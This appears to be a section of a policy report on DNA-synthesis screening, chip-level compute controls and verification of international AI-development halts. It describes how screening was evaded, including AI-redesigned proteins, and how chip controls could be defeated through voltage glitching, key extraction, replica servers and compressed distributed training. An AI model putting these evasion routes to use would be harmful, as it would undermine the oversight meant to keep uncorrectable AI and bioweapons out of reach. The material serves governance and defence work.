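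Baum and colleagues estimated that $50,000 of hardware for the key servers and database could screen all global DNA synthesis for five years, and a $50 computer is fast enough to run the customer's side on a benchtop machine. But they acknowledge that the owner of an unlocked synthesizer can skip the screening and that no software can prevent this, so the machine must have a lock built into its hardware.

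### Dangerous orders that passed

A low false-alarm rate is of little use if screening also misses dangerous orders. In October 2023 researchers linked to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested 38 commercial providers, with the FBI's knowledge, by ordering lightly disguised fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus on behalf of an organisation that did no laboratory work. Thirty-six providers filled the orders.

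The fragments were not infectious, and the companies broke no law by sending them. The test measured resistance to deliberate deception, so it does not show how often companies miss an undisguised order. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who supervised the test, also helped create SecureDNA and had an interest in showing that existing methods were inadequate. Still, a failure rate this high is hard to dismiss, and the customer checks should have caught some of what the software missed. In a brief that calls for compulsory screening, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) says that several American companies will send fragments of the most tightly controlled viruses to home addresses without asking questions.

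AI-designed proteins are a separate problem. Most screening software looks for resemblance to known hazards, but AI tools can give a protein an unfamiliar sequence while preserving its shape and perhaps its function. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested how well existing software detects such proteins. heise online's *Study* reports that they used an openly available AI model to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems.

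Thousands of the variants went undetected. The team then worked with the software's developers on a patch, and in a second trial the patched systems caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec. The team ran the whole study on computers, so nobody knows how many of the proteins would have worked, and a designed protein is still far from a pandemic virus.

The software companies shipped their fixes before the paper appeared, which suggests that researchers can report such weaknesses without revealing them to attackers first. A company that screens orders centrally can install a patch the same day. A benchtop machine that checked sequences against its own stored copy of the list would stay vulnerable until its owner updated it. SecureDNA avoids this by making each machine consult a central database, but then the machine cannot work without a connection.

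### The law in late 2026

| Jurisdiction | What is mandatory | Benchtop machines | What remains voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers, phased in by October 2027 | Covered if new and bought by those recipients | Screening of orders from privately funded buyers |
| European Union | No EU-wide screening duty yet | Covered by the proposed Biotech Act | Most screening, until the act takes effect |
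| United Kingdom | No screening duty | Covered by guidance only | All screening under the 2024 guidance |
| China | No specific duty to screen DNA orders, only general biosecurity law | No specific duty | Screening by individual companies |

The United States has gone furthest. In 2023 its health department recommended that manufacturers of benchtop synthesizers limit access to authorised users, record what the machines print and guard against tampering, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*. A 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal research funding, but President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline.

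*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, explains that the new policy requires anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, keep records for at least eight years and use screening software approved by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A benchtop machine must refuse any job that approved software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Violators can lose their funding at once and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

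The policy reveals more about customers than SecureDNA's design requires. Approved screeners must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so a mistaken match could draw police attention to a scientist. The eight-year archive would help investigators trace an attack, but a later government or a thief could also use it to learn who had been studying what.

The rules do not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that also serve federal grantees may decide to screen everyone, but they are not required to. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would require the Department of Commerce to issue binding regulations, and the House has its own bill. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and cover every supplier, whoever the buyer is. In June,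 the leaders of several AI companies signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening.

The European Commission describes national rules in the EU as "divergent or absent". Its proposed Biotech Act would introduce common duties to screen orders and report suspicious ones, including for benchtop equipment, according to *EU Biotech Act* by the law firm White & Case. The act was still a proposal in August 2026, when the think tank Centre for Future Generations updated its *Emerging biotech atlas part two*.

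Britain published voluntary screening guidance in 2024. By the summer of 2026, ministers were considering legislation that would require laboratories to check their customers and report suspicious requests, according to people familiar with the discussions cited in The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*.

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, regulates biotechnology research in general but does not specifically require companies to screen DNA orders. The country has about 34 per cent of the world's synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. The article argues that the United States and China should discuss screening in their talks on AI, because screening places little burden on AI developers and neither government has a strong reason to oppose it.

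### Keeping the lock in place for decades

The new American policy covers only newly made synthesizers. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports Gronvall's concern that the many machines already in use could still be misused, since the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy them back. If laboratories retired a tenth of their remaining unlocked machines each year, about 35 per cent would be left after ten years and 1.5 per cent after 40. At that rate, old machines would be a serious weakness throughout a ten-year reflection period, but a much smaller one in a longer period.

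Every synthesizer also consumes specialised chemicals. Governments could restrict sales of these chemicals to registered laboratories with locked machines, which would make old or home-built synthesizers harder to use. However, this would create more records about ordinary researchers.

Home-built machines would become the main problem in a longer reflection period. The basic chemistry of DNA synthesis dates from the early 1980s and is in textbooks, so no lock can stop a capable team from building its own equipment. A lock can only increase the time, money and skill they need. If it left only one in 1,000 of the 8,200 undeterrable people in the earlier example able to continue, about eight would remain, and for a contagious pathogen one could be enough. But they would need a workshop and supplies, which would give investigators more to find than a single order typed into a machine.

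An unregulated supplier abroad could undo much of this, because dried DNA travels in a tiny tube and no customs officer can recognise a dangerous sequence by sight. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules might spread without a treaty, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to screen. Companies that sell only at home would not have this incentive. The rules would also do little to stop a government that wants a biological weapon, because it can order its own laboratories to remove the locks. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, so nobody would routinely check whether a government had done so. Locks are therefore better suited to stopping individuals and small groups than states.

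Even a lock that everyone accepted would need regular updates. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* argues that somebody has to pay for them, test them and make sure that suppliers install them. The American policy relies on NIST to do much of this work if it has the money, and 王 quotes the Stanford biologist Drew Endy, who is unsure that it will. A future president could also revise the policy, much as DJI dropped its flight blocks. A law would be harder to reverse, and a treaty that let each member test the others' machines would be harder still.

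Baum and colleagues expect screening to keep pandemic agents out of most people's reach for many years but eventually to fail, when AI tools can design hazards unlike anything in the screening database. They suggest offering the most capable protein-design tools only through online services that log dangerous designs, so that screeners can add them to the database. They also suggest keeping encrypted records of past orders, with the keys divided among trusted parties who would release them only after a catastrophe. Investigators could then search old orders for a hazard that nobody had recognised at the time. The prospect of being traced might deter a cautious attacker, but not one who expects to die in the attack.

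## AI chips that report or limit their own use

Advanced AI chips can't be made in a workshop, whereas a capable team could build a DNA synthesizer from textbook chemistry. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train large AI models. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Large training runs also need many chips. According to figures in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a run of about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations would take 314 of Nvidia's H100 chips a year at full speed, or about 3,800 of them a month. A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 70 megawatts for the chips alone.

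AI training therefore has a chokepoint and, for now, a large footprint, but many harmless activities look like it. As Shavit points out, useful and criminal models need the same hardware and may differ only in their code and data, so a satellite picture of a data centre reveals very little. *Hardware-enabled mechanisms* are features built into a chip that let it report or limit its own use. In a reflection period, their main purpose would be to stop anyone from training an AI that nobody could correct.

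### What a chip could report or refuse

| Mechanism | What goes in | What comes out | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | A random number from a server at a known place | A signed reply, after a measurable delay | Roughly where the chip is |
| Remote attestation | A request for a report | A signed fingerprint of the chip's software and settings | Whether the chip has loaded an approved version |
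| Expiring licence | A signed permit | Computing, until the permit runs out | Who asked for how much |
| Link limit | Data from chips in the same group | Only a trickle of data beyond the group | Almost nothing, once someone has checked the wiring |
| Training snapshot | The part of an AI model in the chip's memory | A short fingerprint of it | Which training run the chip took part in, if inspectors ask |

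A *location check* relies on no signal travelling faster than light. The chip receives a random number, signs it with its own secret key and returns it. If the reply arrives *t* seconds after the number was sent, the chip can be no farther away than *ct*/2, where *c* is about 300,000 kilometres per second. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so the chip is usually much closer than this limit.

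Suppose an owner claims that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a server in Singapore, and the reply takes 6 milliseconds. The chip must be within 900 kilometres of Singapore, so it cannot be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, and a smuggler can only slow a reply down. However, a busy network might delay the reply from a chip that really is in Kuala Lumpur to 20 milliseconds, and then the check could not rule out Hong Kong. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how measurements from several servers can narrow down the area.

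According to TechSpot, the former engineer Tim Fist expects this method to identify the country a chip is in. That is enough to enforce an export ban, and it reveals little else about the owner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies the secret key as the main weakness. Anyone who extracted the key could put a small device near the Singapore server to answer for the chip while the chip was used elsewhere.

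*Remote attestation* uses the same kind of key to sign a fingerprint of the software loaded on the chip. A checker compares this with the fingerprint of an approved version and does not need to see the owner's data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that attestation can provide evidence of how someone used a chip but cannot stop them from running different software. It also describes a common physical attack in which the attacker replaces the chip's built-in software and disturbs the voltage just as the chip checks the signature, which can make the chip accept the replacement.

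A chip with an *expiring licence* stops working unless a manufacturer or regulator renews the licence. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the H100 already has counters for its operations, data transfers and power use, and a licence could set a maximum for each. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, an H100 would use up a licence for 10²² operations in 116 days. Someone planning a run of 10²⁵ operations would need a thousand such licences, so the issuer would almost certainly notice. The issuer would also build up a list of everyone who ran large computations, whatever their purpose.

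A *link limit* lets chips exchange data quickly within a small group but not across a whole data centre. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another and a very slow one to the outside. A finished AI model can still answer questions over the slow connection, because text takes up little space. But groups of chips that train a model together must keep exchanging corrections to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For a model with 100 billion weights, one full set of corrections at two bytes each is 200 gigabytes. Sending it over a link that carries one megabyte a second would take more than two days, and training needs many thousands of such exchanges. The limit becomes less effective if engineers learn to compress the corrections or exchange them less often, and Scher and Thiergart list progress in distributed training among the core difficulties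 of verification.

### Finding a training run afterwards

Shavit's scheme would let owners run what they like but would preserve evidence for inspectors. At random moments, about once every ten days in his example, software built into the chip briefly freezes it and copies the weights in its memory to the owner's own storage. The chip keeps only a fingerprint of the copy. The owner must also keep a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.

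Inspectors later choose chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask for the matching records. They then check that the recorded training would have produced the fingerprinted weights, for example by repeating parts of it. The check is meant to keep the data and the model hidden from the inspectors, but Shavit presents the method as a set of open technical problems. The chip also has no simple way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling.

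Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s secretly completes a run of about 10²⁵ operations in a month, which requires about 3,800 of its chips. Testing a little over 60 chips a month, or about 770 a year, would give inspectors a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that took part. For a run the size of the one that produced GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, they would have to test about 24,300 a year, because far fewer chips would carry the evidence. Shavit estimates that finding a 10²⁵ run anywhere in a world with 10 million faster chips would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021.

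### The FlexHEG design

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device that could carry out most of these functions. A small "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read everything that passes in either direction. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both. If its sensors detect an intrusion, it erases the secret keys, and it could also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

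The guarantee processors in a data centre would exchange encrypted records and add them up. If 10,000 devices had each performed 5 × 10²⁰ operations on a model, they could together certify that its training took less than 10²⁵ operations without disclosing the exact total. The owner could use the system only to prove such claims, or the guarantee processor could enforce rules, such as pausing a large training run until the model had passed certain tests. It might block the chip if it did not receive an update every three months.

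The enclosure would resemble the sealed devices that already protect cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne count four on the market with the highest rating under an American security standard. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although someone did break an older IBM device. It is unclear whether the four could withstand an attack by a government. An enclosure for AI chips would also have to let out far more heat than these devices do. A cheaper version would only show that someone had opened it, which is useful if inspectors visit and don't need the evidence sooner.

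If Nvidia and other designers built the system into new chips, those chips would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in leading AI work. Adding a device to existing chips would be quicker. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one such device in under two years.

The prototypes so far test only parts of the design. Petrie and Aarne mention one that measures a chip's power use in fine detail. Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports compulsory location checks, report that such checks have worked in demonstrations on H100s. These demonstrations show that the timing method works, but not that a chip can keep its key secret from a state with a well-equipped laboratory. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) concludes that full governance built into chips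 is not yet available for most hardware.

### Smuggling and the law in late 2026

American export controls give governments a reason to develop some of this technology now. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers evade the restrictions. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If the 10,000 chips in the lowest estimate were all H100s in one place, they could perform 10²⁵ operations in under two weeks.

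More recent figures come mostly from individual cases. American prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. About $510 million of this equipment allegedly went to China within a few weeks, and the smugglers are said to have shown inspectors replica servers, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). The non-profit C4ADS has linked another $4.6 billion of purchases to the Singapore company Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). A replica might fool an inspector who counts boxes, but it could not sign a message with a real chip's key.

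In May 2025 American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would have required chipmakers to include location technology before export (Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025)). Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who has designed chips, had told Reuters that he also wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for a version that requires neither location tracking nor remote disabling, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

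The government would have a year to require a mechanism for detecting diversion, and periodic on-site audits could count. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that a smuggler who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare. The alleged replica servers suggest this danger is real.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence legislation, which had not yet passed (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia,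 chip sales*).

Nvidia already has its own system, Fleet Intelligence, which customers install on their servers. The software reports temperature, power use and faults to Nvidia's cloud service and can help establish where chips are. On Nvidia's newest chips, it also provides remote attestation. Nvidia says the software only reads data and cannot change a server's settings. At first customers could decline to use it, which made it a poor defence against smuggling, as Jacobs observed in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*.

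On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The software covered more than 100,000 processors by then, but Nvidia had not said what would happen to a customer who refused it (TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it (TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). For example, a Chinese company can rent computing in Malaysia without importing anything. A separate American rule on remote access took effect in November 2026.

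Nvidia accepts tracking but rejects remote control. "There is no kill switch", it told CNBC in a statement that Vietnam Star reproduced. Its chief security officer had argued in August 2025 that such switches would be a gift to hackers. China's main cybersecurity regulator has nevertheless summoned the company for questioning about its verification functions, Tom's Hardware reports. China has an interest in hiding restricted chips from the United States, but its suspicion is reasonable, because a foreign buyer cannot easily confirm that an American chip with a secret design does only what its maker claims.

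### Whoever holds the keys

An expiring licence gives its issuer power over every computer that needs one. If an American agency renewed the licences for the world's AI chips, it could shut down a rival's data centres in a trade dispute by ignoring renewal requests. By then, the chips may help run hospitals, banks and armies. Anyone who stole the signing key could approve forbidden work, and an attack that disabled the licensing servers could halt legitimate work everywhere.

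Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global regime to control computing would have "significant potential for abuse". Their main remedy is to require several major states to approve every rule. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small locks across each chip. It similarly suggests that the chip could need approval from several independent bodies before it runs.

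Splitting the keys is only a partial safeguard, because governments also gain power from being able to withhold signatures. Suppose five governments hold keys and each licence needs four signatures. No government can shut down another's computers alone, but any two can do so by refusing to renew the licence. If a licence needed only two signatures, blocking it would take four governments, but any two could approve a dangerous training run. Licences that last for years reduce the threat of a sudden shutdown, but they also let a smuggled or misused chip keep working for longer.

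Another remedy is to fix the rules at manufacture. For example, manufacturers could build chips that cannot join groups above a certain size, and nobody could later tighten that limit to punish an opponent. Petrie and colleagues also consider a list of permitted uses that no future authority could revoke. But nobody could correct a mistake in such a chip either, and a limit that was safe at manufacture might be far too loose a few years later.

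FlexHEG devices that only verify claims would avoid most of this danger, since they could not switch anything off. Petrie and colleagues argue that such devices would give states no new power to coerce. Verification is therefore the better choice where other countries have time to respond to a violation, but it would not be enough if a single completed training run could produce an AI that nobody could stop.

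Whichever design governments chose, owners would want to know that it contained no hidden control. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design and taking apart randomly chosen chips to check that they match it. This would answer China's complaint better than a company's assurances, but Nvidia and its rivals treat most of their designs as trade secrets. A state that was still suspicious could make its own chips without the device, and the chokepoint would then begin to disappear.

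### When the job fits on an ordinary computer

Better algorithms will weaken chip controls even if nobody bypasses them, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability takes 10²⁵ operations today, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. If that requirement falls threefold each year, after ten years it will be 10²⁵ ÷ 3¹⁰, or about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations, which one H100 chip could perform in 47 hours.

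In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues found that the computing needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Some later estimates of the halving time are shorter. The table starts from 10²⁵ operations and assumes a gaming card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second.

| How fast the requirement falls | Operations needed after ten years | Time on one gaming card |
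|---|---|---|
| By half every 14 months | 2.6 × 10²² | 8 years |
| By half every 8 months | 3.1 × 10²⁰ | 35 days |
| Threefold every year | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 20 days |
| By half every 5 months | 6 × 10¹⁷ | Less than 2 hours |

The last row is hard to believe, because a model has to process some minimum amount of data to learn anything. A gaming card may also lack the memory for a large model. More importantly, every row assumes that research continues at its recent pace for a decade. A reflection period that stopped large AI experiments would probably slow the fall, since many improvements come from such experiments. But the methods already published would remain available, and people could still look for better ones on small machines. Ordinary computers would presumably get faster as well.

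Controls on data centres would start to fail long before the ten years were over. A group of 128 H100s behind a link limit would need about two and a half years to perform 10²⁵ operations. If the computation needed to reach a given capability fell threefold each year, the same group could train an equally capable model in 34 days after three years. Inspectors under Shavit's scheme would then have to test more than 20,000 of a company's 100,000 chips a year to find a run of the reduced size, up from about 770. Old and smuggled chips would also matter much more, because a few dozen would be enough to train such a model.

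Enforcers could respond by lowering the threshold every year. The rules would reach university laboratories first, then small companies, and finally anyone with a good gaming computer. Shavit restricts his scheme to specialised data-centre chips for this reason. He writes that enforcing rules on small-scale AI at the hardware level would require surveilling people's use of their personal computers, which would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

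Locks built into every new processor would have the same problem as an AI company's classifier, which cannot always distinguish a security test from preparations for an attack. A simple size limit would be useless once a dangerous job needed no more computing power than a video game. The lock would then have to examine what people were computing and perhaps why, which would be a form of general surveillance, much like Bostrom's "freedom tag". Enforcers could also tolerate few misses, since anyone with a finished model can copy its weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware.

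Shavit answers that the most worrying models may be those near the frontier, which will continue to need many chips. This is persuasive if the aim is to give society time to adapt to each new capability, but less so for a reflection period, because an AI that nobody can correct would be just as dangerous once it became cheap to make.

How long chip controls last therefore depends partly on how much computation a dangerous AI requires, which nobody knows. If an uncorrectable AI requires 10²⁸ operations today instead of 10²⁵, and the requirement falls threefold each year, it would take a little over six years longer to come within reach of the same computer. After ten years, training it would still take about 640 gaming cards running for a month, which would noticeably raise an electricity bill. Chip controls might therefore last through most of a ten-year reflection period. Over centuries,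 they could work only if the requirement also stopped falling, which would mean restricting research into algorithms that needs little more than a computer.

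## Verifying an agreed halt to advanced AI development

No chip feature can show on its own that a rival government has stopped training more capable AI, because the government might own chips that nobody else knows about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines chip features with external devices and evidence from people. The RAND working paper, which had not yet been formally peer reviewed, covers only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months at a time, so smaller users would stay outside the system.

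### Declared and hidden computers

A verifier has to establish that a state uses its declared computers as it claims, and that it has no undeclared ones. To check the first, inspectors would confirm that the state trained each model as reported and that the model has the required properties, such as an acceptable score on a test of its ability to help with biological weapons. To check the second, they would look for unexplained work in known data centres, and for hidden data centres or scattered chips that could work together. Before 1991, inspectors in Iraq verified only its declared nuclear activities and missed its secret programme.

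Even completely successful verification would show only that states had obeyed a technical rule. Baker and colleagues point out that a model trained with fewer operations than a set limit is not necessarily safe, and that someone has to work out separately whether the rule serves its purpose.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself.

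| Layer | What it checks | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of what each chip ran | Almost everything the chip did, unless the analysis is confidential | Some features are common, but secure versions need research and perhaps new chips |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips matches the declared work | Models, code and users' data, unless the analysis is confidential | Could be added to existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
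| Analog sensors | Whether declared work accounts for a site's power use | Power use, plus the code and data of any work that inspectors repeat | Technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Whatever insiders report, true or false | Nearly ready |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | People's work, contacts and perhaps bodily signs of lying | Ready, except for better lie detection |
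| National intelligence | Any violation | Potentially the private communications of many people | Already in use |

The sensor layer checks a site's electricity use against its declared work, much as a plutonium plant's accounts are checked for missing material. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100 chips, which at full power use about 5,040 megawatt-hours in 30 days. Inspectors rerun samples of the declared work on computers they trust and calculate that all the declared work should have taken 4,000 megawatt-hours. The remaining 1,040 could have run about 2,060 chips for the whole month, enough for roughly 5 × 10²⁴ operations. But an error in the inspectors' estimate of only 2 per cent of the total could hide 200 chips, which could perform 10²⁴ operations in two months.

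A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Inspectors who kept all of it would have the company's models and its customers' conversations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes taps that instead record cryptographic fingerprints of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. An auditor could later choose a fingerprint and demand the matching data, which the owner would send to a sealed facility for checking. A separate gateway would remove hidden signals that this check could not detect.

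*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a scheme that does not require a chip that both sides trust. Simple devices capture and seal the evidence, and more powerful computers with no outside connection examine it. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo reports that it is building a pilot with taps on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A frontier data centre can have thousands of racks.

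Several independent layers of verification are much more likely to detect a secret training run than any one layer alone. Suppose each of the three technical layers has a 60 per cent chance of exposing a run within a year, and each of the three that depend on people has a 30 per cent chance. The chance that all six would miss it is 0.4³ × 0.7³, or about 2 per cent, so the chance of detection is about 98 per cent.

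Suppose the state trains the model at a hidden site, with no taps or sensors and with the chips' own reporting disabled. Unless inspectors notice that the chips are missing, only the three layers that depend on people remain, and the chance of detection falls to 66 per cent. A flaw that affects every layer also limits detection. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the cheating state's spies have obtained the inspectors' plans and can evade all six layers, adding more layers with the same flaw cannot raise the chance of detection above 90 per cent.

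### A draft treaty to stop the race

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a halt that could last for decades. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, believe that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement and be the first members of its Executive Council. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

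The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is low by current standards, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Companies could keep offering existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms keep increasing what a given amount of training can achieve.

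Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 16 chips would need about two years to reach the upper limit, so an owner would be unlikely to break the ban by accident. But they would reach the lower limit in a week, so many medium-sized runs that legally require approval could happen without an inspector watching.

Governments would trace existing chips through sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers, intelligence and surprise inspections, then follow every new chip from the factory. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, since many data centres do not train AI and the chip supply chain is easier to secure. Better methods of distributed training will also let several sites work together as one data centre. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access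 to the chips, then rely less on visits as tamper-resistant chip features became available.

Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they acknowledge that the political will does not exist and that new methods of developing AI could make the treaty less effective.

### AI 2040's Plan A

Plan A, the agreement in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would slow AI development instead of stopping it. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A*. The United States and China would put almost all AI chips in data centres that both could audit, and would gradually raise a shared limit on what AI systems may do. They would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are comparable to the most gifted humans, and use those systems to study how to make superintelligence safe.

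Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes a scheme in which chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with their governments and accept inspections. The chips would eventually carry software that lets either government stop them running. This would make cheating hard to sustain, but it has the same potential for abuse as an expiring licence.

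According to Astral Codex Ten, AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The project's own *Additional research for Plan A* is less definite, saying that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that "substantial uncertainty" remains. At the optimistic end of the project's 80 per cent confidence interval, 0.1 per cent of the world's computing power would escape monitoring. In one branch of the scenario, the secret Chinese programme has about 500,000 of the world's roughly 200 million H100-equivalents, or 0.25 per cent.

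Recent smuggling shows how hard the count could be. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's computing power, which implies a total of around 2 million. The estimate's range spans 1.3 million chips, far more than 1.5 per cent of that total, which is 30,000. Plan A's inspectors would have an advantage over Epoch AI because China would help them and have to declare the smuggled chips too. But a government that wanted to hide some chips could exploit the poor records.

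Whether covering 98.5 per cent of chips is enough depends on the aim. At full speed, 30,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations, MIRI's upper limit, in about nine hours, so the limit would not constrain a state that had hidden that many. AI Futures Project calculates that a covert programme with 1.5 per cent of the chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Plan A can tolerate that many hidden chips because it is meant to end within a decade or two.

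### Telling permitted work from training

Plan A has two kinds of data centre. Research centres may train new models under close observation, while the others may only run approved models. The plan needs a reliable way to prevent secret training in the centres that may only run models.

One method is to cap each rack's external data link at about 10 megabytes a second. However, researchers have trained a model of 72 billion weights by sending heavily compressed corrections only occasionally. A rough extrapolation suggests that the cap would slow training of a trillion-weight model about tenfold. It would have to slow training a thousandfold to make the monitored chips no more useful for secret training than 0.1 per cent of that number left unmonitored.

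Inspectors could also wipe each rack's memory regularly, so that little training progress could accumulate there. But an early test on one rack took around 24 hours and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes unwiped.

A third method is to repeat a random sample of the work and compare the results. If inspectors repeat one job in a thousand, someone who runs 1,000 forbidden jobs has a 37 per cent chance of escaping detection, which falls below 1 per cent at 5,000 jobs. This works if each job is too small to matter alone. The inspectors still need a rule for deciding whether a program is training a model, and a determined cheat would disguise the code. Inspectors who repeat the jobs on their own machines can read the code, but they might leak the owner's algorithms and customers' messages. Using the owner's machines keeps these secrets safer but prevents the inspectors from reading the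 code. One proposed solution is to limit the data and computing behind each output, without examining the code, because training a model needs far more of both than using one.

Astral Codex Ten expects the necessary technology to take one or two years to develop. That seems optimistic, because the pilot covered only a single rack and there is no accepted test for detecting training.

### Four ways to handle research

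Better algorithms could help a covert programme more than extra chips would, so AI Futures Project also had to decide who may see new research. It compared four arrangements and made rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak under the three that allow research to continue.

| Arrangement | Who sees the research | What happens to researchers | Estimated leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone, apart from model weights, some data and a few other secrets | They work in the open, and a public record logs what they do on the research computers | 67 per cent |
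| Filtered transparency | American and Chinese auditors, with edited reports for the public | They work inside a guarded boundary but can leave it | 47 per cent |
| Algorithmic security | Auditors who stay on the site | They live on the site and cannot leave or send messages out | 14 per cent |
| Shutdown | Nobody, since large-scale research stops | They must find other work | Not applicable |

The project recommends total transparency, although this option leaks the most information. It is less concerned about covert programmes than about governments regulating badly because their only expert advisers work for the companies they regulate. If everyone could read the research, outside scientists could find mistakes in a company's case that its model is safe. Companies would also have less reason to race for better algorithms, because their rivals would see each discovery at once. Limiting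 outgoing data to about one megabyte a second would keep the models themselves from leaking quickly.

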